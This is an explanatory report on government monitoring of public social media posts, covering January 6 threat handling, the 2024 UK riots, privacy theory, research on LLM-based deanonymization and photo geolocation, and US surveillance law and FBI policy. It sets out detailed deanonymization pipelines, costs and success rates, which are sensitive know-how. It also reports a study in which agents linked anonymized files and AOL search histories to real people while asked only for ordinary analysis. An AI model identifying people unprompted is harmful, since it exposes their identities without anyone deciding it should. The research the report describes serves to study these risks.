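It is uncertain whether Holzer would have obtained real bombs, because the ones in his case were fakes that undercover agents had supplied. The New York case is stronger evidence for monitoring, because the analyst was searching public posts and the weapon was real. In both cases, people followed up on a particular account before any arrest, and this distinguished these men from the many others who write similar things.

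Follow-up can also clear someone. On January 3, 2021, the FBI received a tip about a social media user who was threatening a mass shooting in Washington on January 6. Agents looked more closely at the user's posts and decided the user did not intend to act, according to GAO's *Capitol Attack* (2023). A successful threat program will produce many cases like this one, which attract no publicity.

Successes are still poor evidence of how well monitoring works overall. Agencies have good reason to publicize a foiled attack but little reason to publish how many alerts their monitoring produced, which an outsider would need to know to calculate its precision.

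### Warnings before January 6, 2021

On January 6, 2021, more than 2,000 people entered the US Capitol while Congress was meeting to certify the presidential election. Many had discussed it openly beforehand. GAO found that all ten federal agencies it reviewed had identified potential threats of violence, from sources that included social media, earlier arrests and informants. Together, seven agencies wrote 27 threat reports about the day. In an earlier review, GAO found that two agencies had named the Capitol or Congress as a target.

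Collection had therefore worked reasonably well, and most of the failures came afterwards. The social media platform Parler sent an FBI office in Texas emails with tips, 45 of which concerned counterterrorism threats. The FBI used nine of them to open or add to entries in its threat-tracking system, and could not tell GAO how staff had handled the other 36. Officials said most of the Parler information was not credible, but FBI rules required staff to record it anyway.

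DHS OIG's *I&A Identified Threats prior to January 6, 2021...* (2022) shows how warnings can go unreported. On December 29, I&A's counterterrorism analysts sent the office's open-source collectors an urgent request for threats about January 6, and warned that the information would be worthless by January 7. Five collectors recorded posts about using weapons and targeting police and the Capitol. One found people sharing a map of the building's entrances and exits, and told a colleague that people might "try and hurt politicians". Two others discussed posts about hanging Democrats, and one joked that it would take a lot of rope. They decided the posts did not meet the threshold for a report, and on January 6 rioters put up a gallows outside the Capitol.

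I&A emailed some threat information to local partners but published no open-source report until January 8. DHS OIG gave several reasons for the delay. Sixteen of the 21 collectors had less than a year's experience, and their training was poor. They also had not fully considered I&A's guidelines, which let them report both explicit threats and information showing a risk of violence "during a heightened threat environment." The posts about storming the Capitol seem to fit that description.

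Collectors were also hesitant because Congress and the press had criticized the office for its reports on journalists and protesters in Portland, Oregon, the previous summer. Just Security reports that DHS lawyers found the office's collectors had produced "information of limited value" in that period. So within about six months the office went from reporting too much to reporting too little. It had become more cautious but no better at telling dangerous posts from harmless ones. An agency can make the same mistake with software by raising the alert threshold after a scandal and lowering it after an attack.

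The collectors' judgments look worse in hindsight than they did at the time. Most of the posts probably deserved little attention individually, because most people who write about hanging politicians never try it. The FBI reviewed 73 domestic terrorism referrals from Facebook between October and January 5 and found only one that concerned possible violence on January 6.

The strongest criticism of how agencies handled online threats before the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol is that they considered the threats one at a time. The majority staff of the Senate's homeland security committee, in HSGAC (2023), concluded that the FBI dismissed individual threats as not credible and failed to assess them as a whole. The base rate is tiny for a particular author attacking someone, but not for a rally like this one turning violent. Supporters of the president had held two large rallies in Washington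 in the previous two months, and people had been stabbed at both. Given that history, hundreds of posts about weapons and the Capitol were good evidence that the rally might turn violent, even if nearly every author was bluffing.

The FBI also lost a key social media monitoring tool when it changed contracts just days before the January 6 attack. It may have missed some warnings as a result, but the agencies already had more warnings than they acted on. When they did act, it made a practical difference. The Capitol Police learned that a group planned to surround the Capitol complex that morning, and sent one platoon out an hour earlier than scheduled.

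### The British riots of 2024

The failure in Britain was partly in collection as well. On July 29, 2024, an attacker killed three girls in Southport, in northern England, and riots spread to many towns and cities within days. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects the police, interviewed more than 330 people and looked closely at 13 police forces. The inspectorate concluded in *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder* that police had not kept pace with online communications and gave too little priority to intelligence about disorder.

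National police assessments had graded the risk of disorder as "low". Inspectors considered this wrong and found that it affected how quickly police called up reinforcements. They also thought the disorder had been predictable, LBC reported. *Norfolk's Police and Crime Commissioner (PCC) response to inspections* (2025), an official reply from one county, gives the fullest summary of the findings. Many forces had invested too little in staff and technology to deal with online content. Several separate teams handled intelligence about disorder, with different priorities and terms, and it was unclear who was responsible overall. One senior intelligence officer told the inspectors that the police "wrote the manual as it happened".

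It is less certain that better monitoring of individuals would have helped. HMICFRS found no conclusive evidence that any group had planned or coordinated the riots. Most of those who incited others were disaffected people rather than organized extremists, and posts spread very quickly. A classifier searching for plotters in mid-July would have found few, because most of the eventual rioters had no plan yet. Police might have seen a general rise in anger, which they could have tracked without scoring individuals. The chief inspector also stressed the importance of neighborhood officers, who learn about local tensions by talking to people.

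Once the riots had begun, police did better at identifying those involved. They made 1,804 arrests and brought 1,071 charges, and the inspectors praised most forces for investigating quickly and thoroughly. By then, police were working from known crimes and specific suspects. Improving the warnings was already a long-standing aim. According to Norfolk PCC, the inspectorate had made recommendations in 2011 on intelligence about disorder, and police had still not carried out all of them.

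## Why is gathering published information a privacy problem?

Many people would say that gathering published information is not a privacy problem. They would argue that someone who posts in public has chosen to let strangers read the post, including police officers, and that an officer who reads it hasn't opened any mail or entered a home. A rule against police reading public pages would also still let journalists, neighbors and stalkers read them.

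Reading public posts is also less intrusive than most other ways to investigate. Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board count open sources among the least intrusive, and people can opt out by restricting their accounts.

The argument that gathering published information is not a privacy problem is weakest where it assumes that people published the information themselves. After Chen and colleagues ran their profiling agent on 30 volunteers, three-quarters of them found information online that had appeared without their consent, and all of them said the sources were beyond their control. Employers, universities and clubs post names and photographs for their own purposes, and web archives keep copies of pages after the publisher deletes them. People cannot prevent either by changing their own account settings.

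The Board's staff also acknowledge that open-source collection carries some privacy risk, especially when an agency combines the results with other information. Critics give three reasons why a collection of posts differs from a single post: combining facts can reveal new ones, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and searching used to take so much effort that almost everyone was protected.

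### What many posts reveal together

One volunteer in a study by Chen and colleagues had a public account about hobbies. Some posts carried location tags from cafes around a workplace in one city, weekend posts came from a second city, and others reviewed expensive restaurants in both. From these, the agent worked out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of disposable income. The volunteer confirmed the results and was shocked, because no single post contained any of them. American courts have also considered this aggregation argument, that combining separate details can reveal private information, in cases about location tracking.

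A few ordinary details can single someone out. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that 87% of Americans have a unique combination of ZIP code, birth date and gender. With roughly 40,000 ZIP codes, 365 birthdays, about 80 birth years and two genders, there are more than two billion possible combinations, several times the number of residents, so most people share theirs with no one. Each further detail multiplies the number of possible combinations.

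Language models can also infer details that a person never stated. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to infer the age and sex of 208 real Reddit users from 93,591 comments, after filtering out comments that gave the answer directly. The model was right about age 81% of the time and about sex 88% of the time. On artificial profiles, which also tested income, occupation, birthplace and other attributes, it was right 87% of the time. These figures are less impressive than they look, because an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age, and random guessing would get sex right about half the time.

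More worryingly, the model relied on little text, typically about 3% of a user's comments, or some 13 comments for a user with the study's average of 450. Removing those comments reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number at random. Deleting a few posts could therefore protect someone, but only if they could tell which ones to delete.

*Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) cautions that much of this research uses tidy text or images that researchers designed to contain sensitive clues, while real online activity is noisy and often reveals little about the person. The Reddit result is therefore better evidence than the result from artificial profiles, but it covers only two attributes.

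A photo can reveal where it was taken even without a location tag. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly gave the place away. Gemini-3-Flash located 26% of them to within a kilometer and 58% to within 25 kilometers, for about 17 cents per photo. Climate, terrain and building style usually narrowed the search to a region, and small local details then identified the spot. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 4,536 photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Gemini-3.8-Flash located 24% to within a kilometer, and GPT-6.1-Sol located 17%.

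Selfies and photos of homes are more sensitive than photos of scenery. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) staged 500 such everyday photos in California and compared how well 13 models and 268 people with no special training could locate them. The models were about twice as likely as the people to guess within 564 meters of the correct spot, the distance at which California law treats a location as "precise". With three guesses per photo, GPT-5 came that close for 22% of the photos.

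Locating one photo to within a kilometer rarely reveals an address, because a circle of that radius can hold tens of thousands of city residents. Several photos reveal more. If a model places a quarter of someone's photos correctly and its successes are independent, it has about a 94% chance of placing at least one of ten photos correctly. The correct guesses for photos taken near home would probably cluster in one neighborhood, while the wrong ones would scatter.

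Jiang and colleagues also found that some specialized programs do well partly by recognizing the photographer. These programs compare a new photo with a library of photos with known locations. One of them, GeoRanker, placed 25% of the Flickr photos within a kilometer, but only 12% after the team removed the same photographers' other pictures from the library. Recognizing the photographer is a flaw in a test of geographic skill, but an investigator could exploit it, because a person's old location-tagged holiday pictures may help locate a new untagged one.

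### The setting in which people share

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity can explain why a single post might cause harm when it reaches the wrong reader, which aggregation cannot. As Chen and colleagues summarize the theory, every flow of information has a sender, a recipient, a subject, a type of information and a "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information passes from one person to another. A flow violates privacy when it breaks the norms of its setting, whether or not the information was secret.

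Suppose a woman with epilepsy asks on an open patients' forum whether a new drug makes other people drowsy. She is both sender and subject, the recipients are other patients, the information is medical, and members understand that they are there to help one another. If a contractor copies her question into a file for an employer, her words stay the same, but the recipient and the terms of sharing have changed. The FBI would treat the post as public because anyone can join the forum, but under Nissenbaum's theory open membership is only one of the facts that matter.

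The theory can allow threat detection. If another member of the forum threatened to attack a school, most people would expect whoever read the post to tell the police, so reporting it would fit the norms of the setting. Copying every member's posts in case one of them turns out to be dangerous is much harder to defend by those norms. The theory therefore distinguishes between two practices that a test based only on whether a post was public would treat as the same.

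The main difficulty with contextual integrity is that somebody has to say what the norms are. Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people, who rated profiles assembled from several sources as more invasive than inferences from a single document. But their answers on whether investigating public information invades privacy at all ranged from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". The researchers take this range as support for contextual integrity, because it suggests that calling information "public" isn't enough to decide whether investigating it is invasive. It also suggests that people disagree about the norm, which is a difficulty for a theory that depends on one. An agency can't look up the expectations of a forum's members the way it can quickly check an account's settings.

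Norms also change. If employers search applicants' accounts for long enough, applicants will come to expect it, and the theory could then justify a practice only because people got used to it. A defender could reply that a norm has to serve the purpose of its setting. For example, patients go to the forum for advice, and it becomes useless if they are afraid to describe their symptoms.

### When searching becomes cheap

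Until recently, most people could rely on practical obscurity, the privacy that remains when information is public but takes a lot of work to find and combine. An investigator might have linked a pseudonymous account to its owner, but would seldom have spent the hours needed without a good reason.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Simon Lermen and colleagues measured how far the cost of identifying anonymous users has fallen. Deanonymization is difficult to test because researchers can't check an answer without knowing who owns the account, which a real pseudonym hides. The team therefore chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They anonymized these users by having a language model summarize each person's posts and remove names, usernames, personal web addresses and code projects that would lead straight to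 the owner. The model kept workplaces, universities, places, interests and the names of colleagues. An LLM agent then searched the web for someone who fit the summary.

The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to answer for nearly all the others. Each profile cost between $1 and $4, which works out at about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. Smaller tests gave mixed results:

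| Whose profiles | Correctly identified | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users who had linked to LinkedIn | 226 of 338 (67%) | 90% |
| Reddit users on academic forums | 13 of 25 (52%) | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing software careers | 9 of 36 (25%) | 90% |
| Scientists in published, anonymized interviews | 9 of 33 (27%) | 82%, judged by hand |

The Hacker News users were easier to identify than most people with pseudonyms, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who links to their LinkedIn page is not trying to hide and has no reason to avoid mentioning an employer or home town, and those clues remain after the link is removed. A whistleblower or an abuse survivor would probably have left them out from the start. The Reddit career group shows how much this matters, because many of its members discussed software in general terms without naming employers or projects. The scientists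 are the most realistic group because their interviews were actually anonymized, but nobody has a list of their correct identities.

The team argues that its reported recall may overstate how many ordinary users the agent could identify, but that the agent should not make more wrong guesses about them. Even so, precision would fall. If the agent still made 25 wrong guesses per 338 people but correctly identified only 34 of them (10%), its precision would drop from 90% to 58%.

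A different experiment is more relevant to background checks because it starts from a known name and looks for a pseudonymous account. The team searched for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A language model first extracted biographical details from each account. Software converted these details into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and used them to find the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile. Other models then picked the most likely account, compared it with the profile in detail, and gave a confidence score that determined whether the system answered.

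With the cutoff set so that 99% of answers were right, the full staged method found 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 4.4% for embeddings alone and 0.1% for an older statistical method. The older method was adapted from a well-known attack that linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It needs structured data, while language models can work from ordinary conversation.

Every LinkedIn profile in this experiment had a matching account, whereas most job or visa applicants have never used Hacker News. The base rate therefore matters here as well. In a further experiment, on Reddit histories split into an earlier and a later half, the team calculated precision for cases where many searches have no right answer:

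precision = (m × recall) ÷ (m × recall + m × w + (1 − m) × f)

Here m is the share of people who have a matching account, w is how often the system picks the wrong account for them, and f is how often it picks any account for someone who has none. The team reports that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the system could find about 9% of matches at 90% precision. That would require f to be about one in a million or lower, but the experiment included only 5,000 people without a match. Even if the system made no mistakes on them, f could plausibly be as high as six in 10,000. At that rate, only about one in 68 of the accounts it picked would be right. An agency that ran such a tool on every applicant could link many people to strangers' accounts.

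Newer research confirms that the capability exists and affects people unequally. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested models on 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. The best models, two of which anyone can download and run, identified the person behind 47% to 48% of the interviews. Masking the names of people, places and organizations offered little protection. In a sample of 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, at least one model still solved 85% after masking.

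Wen and Li also ran smaller models on 1,250 real anonymized interviews. Only 43 (3.4%) repeatedly led to the same person, and the researchers could not confirm any of the matches. This result is not directly comparable with the result for the artificial interviews, because the models differed and the artificial interviews described people with an unusually large public presence. Results also varied by occupation. Counting only confident answers, the models identified on average 51% of professors but 6% of actors. A professor's employer, research topic and publications point to one person, while an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast. Practical obscurity has therefore declined most for people whose work leaves a detailed, searchable record.

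An agent may also identify someone when nobody asked it to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models an anonymized file and a second source with overlapping details, and asked for an ordinary analysis. Claude 4.5 linked the file to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. They also gave an agent with web access 40 old search histories that AOL had released without names, chosen because they repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. The agent identified 10 people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public evidence. An analyst who wants only a summary of opinion on a forum could likewise end up with the posters' names.

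Cheap identification could help police find the author of an anonymous threat against a school, and nobody ever decided that pseudonymous users should be protected by being hard to identify. But the time needed to identify people also limited how many an agency could investigate. If an investigator needs two hours per account, examining a million accounts takes about 1,000 years of full-time work, so the agency has to choose whom to investigate and will usually want a reason. At $4 per account, the agency could examine all million accounts for $4 million without having to choose.

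### Do people hold back?

Monitoring may also harm people whose posts no official ever reads. They may hold back from lawful speech or association because they fear being watched or punished, which is known as a chilling effect. This effect is hard to measure because researchers have to count things people did not say. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022), a case study of Hong Kong's national security law, notes that there is plenty of qualitative research and anecdote but very little large-scale evidence that self-censorship changed political discussion online.

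The best-known study used a natural experiment. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much internet traffic the agency was intercepting. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) compared the use of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after the news. *Wikipedia's Balancing Act* (2022) recounts that Penney found a sudden drop in use and a reversal of the earlier trend. His data covered about two years and only the English-language Wikipedia, and later research did not find a consistent effect across languages.

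Turkey is a harsher example. After the attempted coup of 2016, the government arrested thousands of people, many after investigations into their social media activity. *Self-Censorship Under Law* describes work by Tanash and colleagues, who measured how Turkish users' tweeting changed afterwards. Fear is a plausible reason for people to fall silent under such conditions, but some users may have been in prison and others may have moved to private channels.

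Traffic data of this kind record what people did, so they do not depend on anyone's memory or honesty. A sharp change just after a surveillance story is good evidence that reading behavior shifted, especially if similar but less sensitive topics show no such change. But the data do not show why it shifted. Some readers may have been afraid of being watched, while others may have lost interest in terrorism because the news had moved on.

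Self-reports can help explain why people censor themselves. In a 2017 study, Penney asked American internet users how they would react to hypothetical situations that included government surveillance, and many said they would be more careful about what they wrote. Unions challenging the vetting of visa holders have also collected accounts of self-censorship from their members. Researchers can learn from such accounts who is afraid, what they fear, and which opinions they are withholding. But people often predict their own behavior badly, those who feel strongly are more likely to answer, and members of a group that is suing the government know which answers would help its case.

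None of this research directly measures the effect of AI systems that scan public posts. Snowden's revelations concerned the interception of internet traffic, and the Turkish users had seen people go to jail. The effect of a scanning program would also depend on what people believe about it. A widely publicized program could silence many people even if its software hardly works, but a secret one cannot frighten people who have never heard of it.

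## What limits does United States law place on government collection?

An American agency can usually read a public post without a court's permission. The law is stricter when an agency wants private data such as phone locations, punishes someone for an opinion, or keeps a file on lawful speech. Many of the most detailed rules are the agencies' own policies, which they can change without congressional approval.

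### Public posts and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Under *Katz v. United States* (1967), investigators conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. A search usually requires a warrant, which a judge may issue only if there is probable cause and the warrant describes what investigators will search. If collecting information doesn't involve a search, the Amendment doesn't require investigators to have a reason for collecting it.

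The Supreme Court said in *Katz* that the Fourth Amendment does not protect what people knowingly expose to the public, a rule that plainly covers a post anyone can open. Even posts limited to friends have weak protection. In *United States v. Meregildo* (2012), a federal judge in New York let prosecutors use Facebook posts a defendant had shared only with friends, because one of those friends had shown them to investigators.

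It is harder to say whether collecting thousands of public posts could amount to a search. The argument that aggregation can create a search has had the most success in cases about location. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police obtained a week of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, although many of the movements took place in public. The ruling in effect gave practical obscurity some constitutional protection. Before the digital age, police could rarely follow anyone for long, so people reasonably expected that nobody was recording everywhere they went.

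### Chatrie and phone locations

The leading decision is now the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which arose from the robbery of a Virginia credit union in 2019. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant that required Google to find phones within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied an hour of location data without names, then two hours of movements for a smaller group of phones, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that police hadn't needed a warrant.

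Six of the nine justices disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the Court's opinion, which four others joined, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed only with the result. Google's records were more revealing than those in *Carpenter*, which located the suspect about 101 times a day, each time to an area of at least an eighth of a square mile. Google recorded a phone's position to within about 20 meters, typically 720 times a day, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on.

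The government argued that two hours of movements reveal little about anyone. Kagan replied that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that police with access to a complete database can choose which hours to look at. The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. The doctrine comes from two 1970s cases about bank records and dialed phone numbers. The Court refused to apply it because location records are far more revealing and phone users do not share them in the ordinary sense of "wanting a third party to see or use" them.

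The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. A federal appeals court must now consider whether any properly issued warrant can justify a search that begins with a place instead of a suspect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment*. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, describe two possible standards. Under the stricter one, police would need probable cause to think that everyone in the area committed the crime, and almost no geofence warrant would be valid. The looser one, which Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested during oral argument, would require everyone there to be a likely suspect or witness.

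The decision may also affect fewer cases than its importance suggests, because police can still act without a warrant in an emergency. Google has also stored Location History on users' own devices since July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

*Chatrie* gives much less protection to people who post in public, because they usually want others to see the information. The Court also distinguished *Chatrie* from a 1983 case in which police followed a car with a radio beeper, partly because the car in that case had stayed on public roads. Laperruque and Ringrose acknowledge that this distinction could weaken challenges to license plate readers, or to face recognition at a protest. They think it would be illogical to protect people inside a clinic but not as they walk through its door. Their view has some support from *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*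 (2021), in which a federal appeals court ruled against an aerial program that recorded people's outdoor movements across the city.

A keyword search like the one in the Oregon school example is therefore very unlikely to count as a search under the Fourth Amendment. A lawyer would have a better argument against a detailed AI profile built from ten years of one person's posts, because police once lacked the resources to make such a profile for everybody. But the lawyer would have to explain why someone who chose to publish each post still had a reasonable expectation of privacy in all of them together.

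Courts also disagree about other kinds of data. Fallon, a lawyer writing on his firm's blog, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court found no general expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025). The Supreme Court later took a narrower view of the third-party doctrine in *Chatrie*, which gives defendants a new argument against the Pennsylvania ruling.

### Buying what a warrant would otherwise require

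In both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, police demanded the data from a company. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) points out that neither decision settled whether an agency may buy similar data from a broker. According to Tokson's *Government Purchases of Private Data* (2024), most agencies that have considered the question have concluded that they may buy such data, although some have decided that the Fourth Amendment regulates these purchases.

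Legal scholars disagree too. Kerr (2021), in *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment*, concluded that the government may buy location data without a warrant, while Tokson argues that the Constitution protects much of what agencies now buy. The case for allowing purchases is that the seller hands over the data willingly, so the government doesn't force its way into anything, and that it would be odd if an advertiser or a hedge fund could buy a file that the FBI could not. At the March 2026 hearing, Senator Tom Cotton defended the FBI's purchases as fair game, The Washington Times reported, while Senator Ron Wyden called them a violation of the Fourth Amendment.

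The argument against such purchases is that the phone's owner never agreed to the sale, and the data reveals just as much whether the government demands it or buys it. *Chatrie* strengthens this argument. Someone who shares control of a house can often consent to a police search of it, and a broker might claim similar authority over its files. But Kagan compared Location History to a personal journal that belongs to the user, even though Google stored it. A court that viewed a broker's location files the same way might doubt that a company could consent on the user's behalf. It might also distinguish the two, because people don't use a broker's files to recall where they have been.

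Immigration and Customs Enforcement has argued that the data it buys raises no Fourth Amendment concern because it is tied to advertising codes instead of phone numbers. Laperruque and Ringrose reject this argument because others can link the codes to people. A phone's location data usually identifies its owner if it shows the same house every night and the same office every weekday.

*End-Running Warrants*, a law journal article, found that the government's warrantless purchases of data from brokers broke no existing statute and that courts had not yet ruled on whether they were constitutional. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally stops phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government, but it does not stop an app developer from selling location data to a broker, or the broker from selling it to the FBI. The Fair Credit Reporting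 Act restricts some broker files, mainly those used to make decisions about jobs and credit.

A ruling may take years. Ringrose and Laperruque, who works for the privacy advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, note that agencies keep their purchases secret, so defendants seldom learn there is anything to challenge. In *Chatrie*, the Court ruled seven years after the warrant was issued.

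### The First Amendment and the right to sue

The First Amendment protects association and speech, including most angry or offensive posts. It does not protect a true threat, meaning a serious expression of intent to commit violence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also show that the speaker at least recklessly ignored the risk that others would find the words threatening. An agency looking for such threats will read much protected speech.

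Officials may not retaliate against people for protected speech. A person suing for retaliation must show that an official, because of the speech, did something harmful enough to deter an ordinary speaker. The official can still win by proving that they would have done the same thing anyway. Arrests are especially hard to challenge, because under *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019) probable cause for the arrest usually defeats the claim. If police find a protester through a critical post and then arrest the protester for trespassing, probable cause for the trespassing arrest may defeat a retaliation claim.

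Officials also may not discriminate by viewpoint, treating people worse because of the opinions they express. An agency that looked for threats only in posts opposing immigration enforcement would be vulnerable to a claim of viewpoint discrimination. It would face much less legal risk if it looked for threats against a particular courthouse, whatever the writer's politics.

In both kinds of case, people must first show that monitoring harmed them, which is difficult if officials only read their posts. The main obstacle is *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). After riots in the late 1960s, the US Army gathered information on civilian political activity, mostly from news reports and from agents who attended public meetings. Activists sued, saying the program discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4, holding that merely feeling discouraged from speaking does not give a person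 standing, or the right to sue, without a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one.

The Court extended this reasoning in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers and journalists had spent money to avoid possible interception of their communications, for example by traveling to meet contacts in person. The Court held that people cannot create standing by paying to protect themselves against a harm that is not certainly impending. This makes secret programs hard to challenge, since the people with the strongest complaint may be unable to prove that anyone watched them.

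Some plaintiffs have overcome *Laird* by showing something more than fear:

- **Lost members.** In *Presbyterian Church v. United States* (1989), immigration agents had secretly recorded church services. An appeals court let the churches sue because they said that members had stopped attending.
- **Publicity.** In *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting of Friends v. Tate* (1975), an appeals court found nothing unlawful in police keeping files on people at public meetings. But it allowed a claim that police had named some of them on television.
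- **Discrimination.** In *Hassan v. City of New York* (2015), Muslims said that New York police had monitored them solely because of their religion. An appeals court held that the unequal treatment was itself an injury.

These cases suggest that a visible consequence, or evidence of whom an agency singled out, will help more in court than surveys in which people say they feel less free. *UAW v. State Department* and *AAUP v. Rubio* apply First Amendment arguments to noncitizens who fear losing their visas over their opinions.

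### Files on lawful speech

The Privacy Act of 1974 comes closer than either amendment to regulating the collection of public posts. It generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, even if they spoke in public. An agency may keep such a record if a statute or the person concerned authorizes it, or if the record is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity."

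The last exception is broad, and courts disagree about whether it must still apply after an agency has collected a record. In *J. Roderick MacArthur Foundation v. FBI* (1996), the appeals court in Washington, DC held that a record may remain if it was pertinent when the FBI collected it. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), an appeals court in California also required a reason to keep the record. The FBI had written a memo about the editors of the website Antiwar.com, and its San Francisco office then declined to investigate them. The court ordered the FBI to delete the memo.

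The Act has other gaps. It protects only citizens and permanent residents, and does not apply to local police. People can win damages only if the agency broke the rule intentionally or willfully and they lost money as a result, which rarely happens when a file sits forgotten.

A federal regulation, 28 CFR Part 23, fills part of the gap for state and local police. It covers criminal intelligence databases that several agencies share and that receive certain federal crime-control grants. An agency may add a person only if it reasonably suspects that the person is involved in a crime. It may record political, religious or social views only if they relate directly to that crime, and it must revalidate or delete each entry within five years. The rule does not cover a separate national system for sharing reports of suspicious activity, which has a lower standard than reasonable suspicion. A federal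 appeals court upheld that system in *Gill v. Department of Justice* (2019).

Some states and cities set stricter limits, though these do not bind the FBI. Oregon law forbids police to collect information about a person's political, religious or social views unless the information directly relates to a criminal investigation and they have reasonable grounds to suspect that person. New York City's police follow the Handschu guidelines on investigating political activity, which resulted from a 1971 lawsuit. Cities including Seattle and Oakland require their councils to approve new surveillance technology, but whether a social media subscription counts depends on each city's definitions.

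### The framework for commercial data

Intelligence agencies have separate rules for purchased data. ODNI issued its *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* in May 2024, two years after its expert panel described the risks. The framework's strictest rules apply to "sensitive" data, such as a collection likely to contain a substantial volume of information that identifies Americans.

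Before acquiring sensitive data, an agency must weigh the data's likely value against the privacy, security and accuracy risks that the agency cannot reasonably reduce. It must also protect the data and periodically reconsider whether to keep it. The framework doesn't require a warrant, and the agency seeking the data makes the assessment itself.

The framework remains in force in revised form. According to *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*, a policy memorandum expressly replaced the May 2024 document, and ODNI amended it in February 2025. Under Space Force (2026) guidance, units must still follow the framework. These rules cover the intelligence agencies, so they apply to the FBI's intelligence work but not to Immigration and Customs Enforcement or a city police department.

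The FBI also has its own policy, dated December 2023, which requires several of its offices, including privacy lawyers, to approve acquisitions of commercial data. In May 2024, it told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that it had no standard definition of sensitive data and would adopt whichever one ODNI or the Justice Department approved. Because many of the policies were so new, the Board's staff could not judge how well they worked.

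### How the FBI limits its own searches

The FBI's rules become more permissive as a case develops. The Board's staff describe three stages:

| Stage | What the FBI needs | What employees may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Before an assessment | A rational reason tied to a crime or national security threat | View public pages and search government and paid databases, even if no tip has come in |
| Assessment | An authorized purpose and a clear objective, but no particular evidence and no supervisor's approval | Also set up automatic repeat searches and, in some circumstances, use accounts with fictitious details |
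| Predicated investigation | Evidence of a crime, threat or foreign intelligence activity, and in criminal and security cases a supervisor's approval | Also use methods such as electronic surveillance, with a warrant where the law requires one |

Every open-source method is therefore available by the second stage, before the FBI has evidence of wrongdoing. The FBI can justify this because an assessment exists to find out whether a threat is real, and reading public posts is a fairly unintrusive way to check. But the evidence requirement comes too late to limit open-source work. The earlier limits depend on how strictly supervisors interpret words such as "rational" and "authorized".

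Some tools have stricter conditions. FBI employees need an open assessment or investigation to use Clearview AI, which recognizes faces, or ZeroFox, which searches social media. They usually need one for Babel Street too, although the FBI sometimes uses it before opening one. Employees can use Accurint, a LexisNexis records service, without an open case if they have privacy training, a need for the information and a supervisor's approval. Experian, a credit reporting company, sends the FBI quarterly updates of phone records that include unpublished numbers and last known addresses. Employees can search these records without a supervisor's approval.

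This ranking places face matching and social media searches above broker files in risk. That makes sense for a search of thousands of strangers' posts but is less convincing for a search on one person. Accurint can return a person's bankruptcies, property records, vehicles and court cases, which may reveal more than their public posts.

The FBI has no special rules for deleting open-source information, so it keeps the information as long as the case file or system that holds it. Employees who search on their own initiative may keep the results only if the results fall within an open case or help justify opening one. They have more freedom when responding to a tip. In the Board's example of the car outside an Ohio church, the FBI clears the owner but still records its findings, including his ties to a nearby religious organization.

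That record would also have to satisfy the FBI's rules on speech and religion. Employees may collect or keep information about how an American exercises First Amendment rights only if doing so is logically connected to an authorized purpose, does not materially interfere with those rights, and uses the least intrusive reasonable method. If the FBI finds that it kept records in violation of the Privacy Act, it must destroy them. In a court that followed *Garris*, the cleared man could ask why the FBI still needed to know about his religion.

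The FBI says it does not audit every query because vendors would have to store its searches. That is a fair reason, since a company would then hold a sensitive log of everyone the FBI has looked up. Instead, supervisors review case files every 90 days for most cases, or every 60 days for probationary employees. The FBI also audits user accounts for several commercial tools once a year. But the main reviews cover assessments and investigations, so they may miss an improper search by someone who never opened a case.

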